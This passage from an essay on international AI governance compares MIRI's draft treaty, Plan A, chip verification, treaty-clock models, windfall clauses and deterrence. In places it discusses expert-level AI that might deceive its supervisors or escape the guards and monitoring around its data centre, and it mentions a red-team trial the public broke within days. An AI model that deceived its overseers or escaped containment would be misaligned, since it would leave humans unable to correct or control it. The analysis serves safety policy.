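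- **Enforcement.** Members can respond to a serious violation with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the data centres involved.

People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. New models would be much weaker, because frontier developers now train with about a thousand times as much compute as the cap allows.

The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, so a small owner could hardly break it. But the same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so small owners could do some work that the agreement would require to be reported.

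The ban on research exists because, as methods improve, developers can train more capable models under the same cap on compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a model trained at MIRI's cap in ten years would be about as capable as today's frontier models. Slowing this research would keep the cap effective for longer, but the ban is also the hardest part to enforce. A new method can fit on a few pages, and the same experiment may make a model both cheaper and easier to control. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

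### Plan A and its three dates

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a story that runs to 2040. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American government makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically and cheat when it benefits them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan.

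In this story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, which is close to the last opportunity because superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. After a series of alarming models, the US government is convinced that it cannot control AI while the race continues. China agrees because it has similar fears and, being behind, finds an enforced tie attractive. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months. Companies then resume training under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

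In the AI Futures Project's scenario, development pauses in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The group hopes that today's alignment methods will still mostly work at that level. If they don't, guards, monitoring and slow network connections could keep the systems inside their data centres, though these measures would not contain a superintelligence. During the pause, billions of copies of the AI could work on alignment.

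The plan would restart development in 2040. It allows about five years for that research because a longer pause has dangers of its own. The agreement might collapse, a secret project might succeed, or chips and methods might improve until a small laboratory could train a dangerous model. Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to threats that AI could help counter, such as engineered pandemics.

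The last date is the most flexible. Astral Codex Ten says the quick restart is there partly for the story, and that people should give trustworthy AI systems until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure about superintelligence. The first date is more worrying. The project's earliest median forecast for fully automated software engineering is 2027, so a 2029 agreement might come two years after that automation. The monitoring equipment would also take one or two years to prepare, so governments would have to start on it well before they were ready to sign.

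The two drafts differ most over whether anyone should build AI as capable as the best human experts before alignment is solved. Plan A relies on such systems to do alignment research. MIRI's draft would leave that research to people and weaker models, which is slower but safer if expert-level AI could deceive its supervisors or escape. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. The choice depends on whether people can control expert-level AI for five years, and on whether governments can keep a stricter agreement for much longer.

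### What inspectors can count

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. But inspectors can count the hardware it needs. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and needs power lines and cooling that satellites can see. Only a handful of companies design the best chips, and a few factories in Taiwan, the United States and China make them.

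Under Plan A, the two governments would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Each declares its chips and data centres.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with the sales records of chip designers and factories, and trace missing chips to their owners.
3. Owners move their chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors may visit.
4. Auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.
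5. Other auditors stay at the chip factories and make sure that new chips go only to licensed sites.

The equipment has to show what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering customers' questions requires much less traffic between machines. A device that limits or records this traffic can therefore help auditors confirm that a site is only serving customers.

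Checking permitted training is harder, because neither side wants to show the other its code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, suggests adding a data centre that both sides trust to run calculations without revealing secrets. A company could declare each piece of work, and the shared data centre could repeat a random sample and compare the results. If 1% of the declared pieces concealed forbidden training, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The report estimates that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it is less optimistic about some other AI activities.

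### What they could miss

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. A country with chips equal to 10 million H100s would still have the equivalent of 150,000 hidden. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would exceed MIRI's training cap in under five hours and match a present-day frontier training run of 10^27 FLOP in just over six months.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage. Such a project would be less dangerous under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because under Plan A everyone else would have expert-level AI by 2035. Under MIRI's draft, 150,000 hidden chips could produce the most capable model in the world.

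New methods are even harder to track than chips. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, compares four ways of handling them. Its estimates of how much would leak to secret projects are very rough.

| Approach | Who can see the research | New methods that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with edited reports for others | About 47% |
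| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors, who may not leave or send information out | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Not applicable |

Plan A would have companies publish nearly all their code and experiments, even though this would leak information, but keep their models' weights secret. The supplement argues that governments are more likely to regulate badly than to lose to a secret project, and that outside scientists could catch their mistakes. Publication would also reduce the pressure to race, because a company that found a faster but less safe method would have to share it with its competitors immediately, and so would have little reason to look for one.

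To protect the model weights, each research campus could send out only about one megabyte of data a second. Copying out a 10-terabyte model at that rate would take almost four months, even if the transfer used the whole connection and nobody noticed. That delay is useful but far shorter than the decades Astral Codex Ten mentions.

### Why an agreement may have a clock

Counting chips is useful only if a government can act on what inspectors find. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much time a government would have to do so. He models a leader and a follower that is six months behind when both pause. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimate for China, he initially assumes that a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's paused level. This catch-up time is longer than the six-month lead because the follower gains less from copying as fewer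 of the leader's methods remain to copy.

The leader has to discover the breakout and restart its own programme before the catch-up time runs out. The response window is the time available for discovery. It equals the catch-up time if restarting takes no time.

Gan then gives each country a score for every outcome: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. These scores form a strict prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement without monitoring would fail. With monitoring, a country caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts and both race.

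1. If the chance of being caught in time is *P*, a breakout is worth 1.0*P* + 3.2(1 − *P*) on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *P* is about 32%.
2. If inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average, they catch a breakout within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *mw* to be about 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
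4. The shortest response window that satisfies both conditions is 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

An agreement can hold if each country gains at least as much from pausing together as it must pay for the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive. In this example, it can hold as long as the response window is at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during a pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that breaks out later has more chips to close it with.

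| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Average time to a discovery needed for deterrence | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so from month 18.9 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and verifying it, would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

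Gan chose the scores for illustration and says no evidence guides some of them, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it is a problem for Plan A, which needs a five-year pause. Plan A also raises both countries' ceilings together, so neither would have much of a lead when the pause began. When two countries are level, one that breaks the agreement takes the lead at once, and Gan finds that an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a country needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, the agreement could last until month 12.4.

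Limiting the number of new chips would allow more time, which is a reason to monitor chip factories, as MIRI proposes, even under a looser agreement. The AI Futures Project sees the same danger in unused compute, which could cause a very fast takeoff if an agreement ended. Plan A proposes threatening to destroy that compute as a deterrent.

Deterring a breakout is also different from preventing one. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent everything they gained from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed about half the time. That might be acceptable between two governments that calculate as Gan assumes, but alarming if one had a leader who liked taking risks.

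The threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so monitoring can't deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. A government that wants an agreement because it thinks racing is almost suicidal therefore has the least reason to carry out the threat that supports it.

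### How the limits should end

A pause that countries can keep only for a limited time needs a plan for what comes next. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at eight cases of earlier treaties, including ones on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None set out the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled, and they mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

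Finke assumes a cap on training compute and asks when governments should raise it. He judges each possible condition for raising the cap on accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met. It rates highly on sovereignty if a government has a plausible way out, and on precedent if similar clauses have worked before.

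| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
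| A condition to be written later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

Finke cares most about accuracy, which favours progress in safety and resilience, but nobody has yet defined how much progress would be enough. A council of experts could decide, but governments might not accept its judgement. Test results would be clearer, but companies would work towards passing the test whether or not doing so made their models safe. Finke cites a safety trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a model and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days.

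MIRI's draft would keep its limits in place until several conditions are all met. Finke lists three of them: a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend those years working out the conditions for raising the cap, and the members would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. A member could also leave after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke would drop this right if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

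Postponing the hardest question makes it easier for governments to sign, but it favors any country that wants the limits to end. A country that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and start training in year six. Limits that stayed in place until everyone agreed to lift them would favor the most cautious member, and fewer governments would join. Finke's version probably has a better chance of being signed. Gan's clock suggests that even five years may be too long without cheap monitoring or limits on new chips.

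### Who would hold the power

Plan A would give the US and Chinese governments joint control of almost all the world's AI chips. Other countries would get access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Once alignment is solved, AI systems would take control of nuclear weapons and could stop coups, while people would keep control of policy. Anyone who distrusts either government, or the engineers who certify those systems, has good reason to object.

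The AI Futures Project replies that a race would concentrate power even more, in whichever company or government won it. Publishing research would help several companies in several countries keep up with each other and let outsiders see abuses. This reply is fair if a race would end with a single winner, but it is less convincing if AI becomes an ordinary industry with many suppliers, because the plan would then have created a powerful control system to prevent a monopoly that would not have formed anyway.

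*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor chip use but gives no procedure for making decisions. Suppose that in 2033 China wants to raise the capability ceiling and the United States thinks the evidence of safety is too weak. If either country can block the change, the one falling behind economically may threaten to leave the agreement, but if neither can, the ceiling limits nobody. Finke's proposed organisation could host such disputes, but he too leaves the final decision to the members.

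### What people would give up

According to Semafor, people who want faster AI development have criticised Plan A and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people can benefit from abundance only if they avoid the risks. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown in which the economy grows explosively and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

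If that forecast is right, Plan A would delay few of AI's benefits, and adjusting to the speed of change would be a bigger problem than the delay. But the forecast comes from the people who wrote the plan, and it depends on expert-level AI being both controllable and widely available. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would keep current applications, but for as long as its limits lasted, people would go without the medicines and discoveries that stronger models might provide. The case for it depends on the chance of extinction being high enough to justify that loss.

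### What nuclear and other treaties suggest

The earliest attempt to control a technology this dangerous failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan would have required it to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own research while the United States still had the only weapons. It rejected the plan and tested a bomb in August 1949.

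An AI agreement would face the same problem of who makes concessions first. If China had to accept inspectors and a freeze while the United States kept better models and more chips, it would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. Plan A handles this better than the Baruch Plan did, because both sides open their data centres at the same time and later accept a shared ceiling. MIRI's low cap on training would also bind both sides from the start, although the United States would keep its better existing models.

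Other treaties failed later. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited the size of warships since 1922. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Plan A needs 11 years from signature to restart, which is a long time, but several of these treaties lasted at least that long.

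The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for secret cheating. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted. That convention had no inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has them, and in 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but no government had a response it was willing to use, and Gan's condition requires such a response as well as detection.

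Supporters can also point to successes. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade; nine have them today. The Montreal Protocol phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because their leaders believed the danger was real. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Rivals can therefore reach an agreement in order to survive, but only if both think their survival is at stake. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

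Time is also short. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent negotiation. A crisis can speed up negotiations. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could agree this quickly because their governments had spent years on earlier drafts and could check compliance with their own instruments, without inspectors in each other's countries. Draft AI treaties now exist, but governments still have to build and test most of the instruments for checking compliance.

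## Changing what the winner gains: shared profits, joint projects and deterrence

Some proposals would change what a developer or a state can expect to gain by coming first, whereas rules on training and release are meant to change how fast developers move. Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away part of its profits. In a joint project, former rivals work together and share the gains. Under a policy of deterrence, a state that tries to win alone expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

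### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. The amount donated depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

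Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Share owed | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

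The company would owe $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. With world output at roughly $120 trillion today, the 20% rate would start at a yearly profit of about $1.2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached that bracket. They included the 1% bracket so that a company would get used to paying while the sums were small and would struggle to argue in court later that it had never meant to be bound.

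They mainly wanted to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality. But *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, suggested that spreading the money across borders could also make countries compete less fiercely for the benefits of AI.

### What the clause does to a race

Bova and colleagues keep the rule from the 2013 race model that the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, but they have every company promise to give away a share *t* of its winnings. The number *d* measures how much worse a company thinks it is for the money to go to the chosen causes than to keep it, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). Enmity falls because a company that loses the race misses out on only the part of the prize that the winner keeps.

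The table applies this to a leader with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a *d* of 0.2. In the last column, winning safely and keeping everything is worth 1.

| Share given away | Enmity under the clause | Risk of disaster | Value of the race to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 56% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 67% | 0.19 | 0% | 0.87 |

The leader more than doubles its expected gain by giving away two-thirds of the prize, because it no longer has to take risks to stay ahead. The 10% row is close to what the company in the 2060 example would pay, so the 2020 rates would hardly affect the race. Companies that wanted the clause to make them safer would have to promise much more.

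The clause doesn't lower the risk if *d* is 1, because rivals then dislike the donations as much as a disaster. If the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway, the clause only costs it money. A leader that already knows everyone's capabilities gains from signing only if *d* is below 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety level without the clause. In the example, that limit is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

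Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. A company that signs before anyone knows who is ahead usually has no reason to leave later, though the eventual leader would like to negotiate a weaker clause. These results depend on two generous assumptions: that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. If a company could safely earn a windfall from AI, it would have much less to gain from calming its rivals.

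### Who would spend the money

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the clause could make racing worse. A chief executive normally has personal control of perhaps a few per cent of a company's profits, but if management chose the good causes, the winning executive would direct up to half of the profits. Many technology executives have strong and opposing political views, so each might try harder to stop a rival from gaining that influence. The losing executives would also receive less as investors, since many own shares in their competitors through funds.

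The race model supports this objection. If the winner values its chosen causes as highly as its own profits, and its rivals like those causes no better than they like the winner, the donations have no effect, because enmity stays at 0.5 whatever share the winner gives away.

A commenter replied that the 2020 report sketched trusts outside the developer's control. The post's author answered that he was criticising attempts to put the clause into practice, and that he knew of no signatory that had set up a legally binding trust. He suggested that companies name the beneficiaries in advance, and preferably all name the same ones. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes one candidate, a body that would hold the money for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. A chief executive would find it hard to use a fixed payment of that kind against rivals, so it would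 reduce the pressure to race more than a fund with broad discretion would.

### Whether the promise would hold

Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, so a shareholder might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues think the promise would survive in Delaware. Courts there defer to directors on reasonable donations, and they judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. A company with a 1% chance in 2019 of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards faced an expected cost of about $650 million, discounted at 10% a year. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million, in the same 2010 dollars. Share options can likewise look cheap when a company grants them and turn out to be worth billions.

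This defence weakens as the windfall gets closer. If the same payments had a 10% chance of beginning in ten years, their expected cost would be about $170 billion. A court would find it much harder to call that an ordinary gift, and directors would be less willing to offer it. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less likely to sign once they could see a windfall coming. OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, which helps because their directors have to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

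Investors could also prefer a competitor that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares and selling new investors other shares with a stronger claim on the profits. Paying in shares makes little difference by itself, because a company can issue shares to raise cash or use cash to buy them back. The stronger claim would reassure investors, but selling enough of these shares would leave little for the donation. A clause that binds every competitor at once would avoid the problem.

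Enforcement would be hardest when the most money was at stake. Careful drafting could stop a company from moving its profits to a subsidiary. But a company earning more than 1% of world output could afford to fight any trust in court for years and lobby to change the law.

No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's limit on investor returns, which capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake until the company removed it in 2025. OpenAI's non-profit foundation received about 26% of the restructured company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That right resembles a windfall clause because its value depends on extreme success, but the foundation has no duty to share the gains with OpenAI's rivals or other countries.

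Anthropic's founders have personally pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and staff have committed shares too, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). The founders choose the causes, so the pledge does little to reassure a competitor. Anthropic looks to governments to share out the company's profits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy proposals include basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing if unemployment reaches an unprecedented level. A tax on profits would bind every company in a country, and a board could not drop it. But it would mostly benefit that country's own citizens, so it would do little to reduce a foreign government's fear of losing.

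### Building it together

CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954, is the usual model for a joint AI project. Its members pay in proportion to their national income, and it publishes its results. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a similar European laboratory for AI, costing €30–35 billion over three years. Hassabis has also spoken in favour of a CERN-like project for the last steps towards AGI.

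CERN never stopped others from building accelerators, and it competed with the American laboratory at Brookhaven from the beginning. A joint AI laboratory that competed with others in the same way could make the race worse. If three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0 and an enmity of 1, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 60% risk of disaster. If the two weaker teams merge and reach 1.3, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Merging reliably lowers the risk only if the leader takes part, or if the new laboratory works on safety and stays out of the race.

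The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would avoid this by being the world's only developer of advanced AI. Its members would ban all such work elsewhere and share the benefits of their own. In 2025, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggested a less drastic option, a coalition led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, which launched the first commercial communications satellites and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment.

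| Design | Who else may build frontier AI | Effect on rivalry | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory (CERN) | Anyone | Falls among members, but outsiders face another competitor | Many developers |
| Coalition (Intelsat) | Countries outside it | Falls among allies, may rise with China | Mostly the leading member |
| Single developer (MAGIC) | Nobody | Ends if every country joins and complies | One organisation |

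Merging all the projects into one would do the most to end the race, but it would also concentrate the most power. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 against merging even the Western projects. Competing developers can expose each other's abuses, and customers can switch between them. A single project would lack these checks, and anyone who seized control of it would face no rival of comparable power.

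Voting rules offer some protection. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat's votes, and a later agreement limited any member to 40%. If major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, a member with 40% can block them but can't make them alone. However, voting rules offer little protection if all the data centres are in one country, because its government could take them over. Members could spread the computers among several countries and require more than one country to approve each new training run.

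Partners in a joint project can also turn against each other. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs under the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with its allies. Britain tested its own bomb six years later, drawing on what its scientists had learned. A joint AI project would similarly teach every member most of what it needed to break away and develop advanced AI on its own. The single-developer design would also need the same verification as a treaty that bans frontier training.

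Countries that stay outside a project will want something in return for not starting their own. Researchers at GovAI (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggest they could receive computing resources, access to AI systems, or money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries give up nuclear weapons and can get help with civil nuclear power. Such help can be diverted to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Money or access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers is therefore safer to offer than chips, though a country that fears dependence may value it less.

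### Threatening to stop whoever gets too far ahead

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claimed that it already described relations between the leading AI powers. Their reasoning runs as follows:

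1. A state that gets superintelligence first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals regard both outcomes as threats to their survival.
3. A frontier project depends on large, vulnerable facilities, so rivals can disrupt it before it succeeds.
4. The leading state knows this and expects to be stopped.
5. It therefore has little to gain from trying to win alone, and more reason to negotiate limits.

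Suppose holding back is worth 3 to the leading state, dominating the world is worth 10 and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If rivals stop the attempt with probability *q*, trying is worth 10(1 − *q*), so deterrence works when *q* is above 70%. If dominance is worth 30, *q* has to be above 90%, so a larger prize requires a more reliable threat.

Rivals must first notice the attempt. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that they might miss it, since a breakthrough could come from a better method and leave few signs for spies to detect. Rivals could also mistake ordinary progress for a bid to dominate and attack without cause. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that deterrence would need clearer conditions for action than Hendrycks and his co-authors had given. Full recursive self-improvement is a natural trigger, but by the time a rival was sure it had begun, it might have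 only weeks left to act.

The threat also has to be believable. If a war would be twice as bad for the rival as American domination, and the rival sees a 20% chance that an American project will lead to domination, it should interfere only if the chance of starting a war is below 10%. That condition is hard to meet early on. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over work that looks harmless. They think a government would be more willing to take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat is therefore most credible late in development, when there is the least time to carry it out.

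Two past cases give some support to these doubts. In 1963 the United States considered stopping China's nuclear programme by force and raised the idea with the Soviet Union, but it did not act, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then moved its nuclear work into a larger, secret programme. AI developers who feared an attack could also hide and disperse their computers, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

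Finally, both sides have to keep the conflict limited. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires attacking a country that has attacked nobody. Rendall and colleagues add that a dispute over AI could become entangled with the dispute over Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips. A government that expects sabotage would also be quicker to mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack.

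Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics later in 2025, arguing that deterrence does not need perfect information or exact red lines, and that the critics had not offered a better way to handle a state that raced anyway. The first point is fair, since a leading state may hold back if it merely suspects that its rivals will notice. But vague limits also make it easier for a state to cross a line without knowing it. The second point is strongest if talks fail altogether. No government has publicly adopted MAIM, so nobody yet knows whether it deters anyone.

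### Reducing hostility or relying on it

A windfall clause makes losing the race less painful, and a joint project turns some of the losers into partners. Both reduce enmity, which deterrence depends on. A rival that did not much mind an American victory would have no reason to risk a war to prevent one, and the Americans would know it. A government that relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore has to keep its rival convinced that it fears losing and is prepared to act. If the threat fails to stop the race, that fear leaves both sides less willing to spend time on safety.

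Threats and shared benefits can still work together. In the example above, deterrence required a 70% chance of stopping the leader when holding back was worth 3. If an agreement to share the gains from AI raised that value to 5, a 50% chance would be enough, because the leader would have something to lose by breaking the agreement. Sharing is also the easier first step, since a company can sign a windfall clause without waiting for a treaty. Trying sabotage first and failing could make every later offer to share look like a trick.
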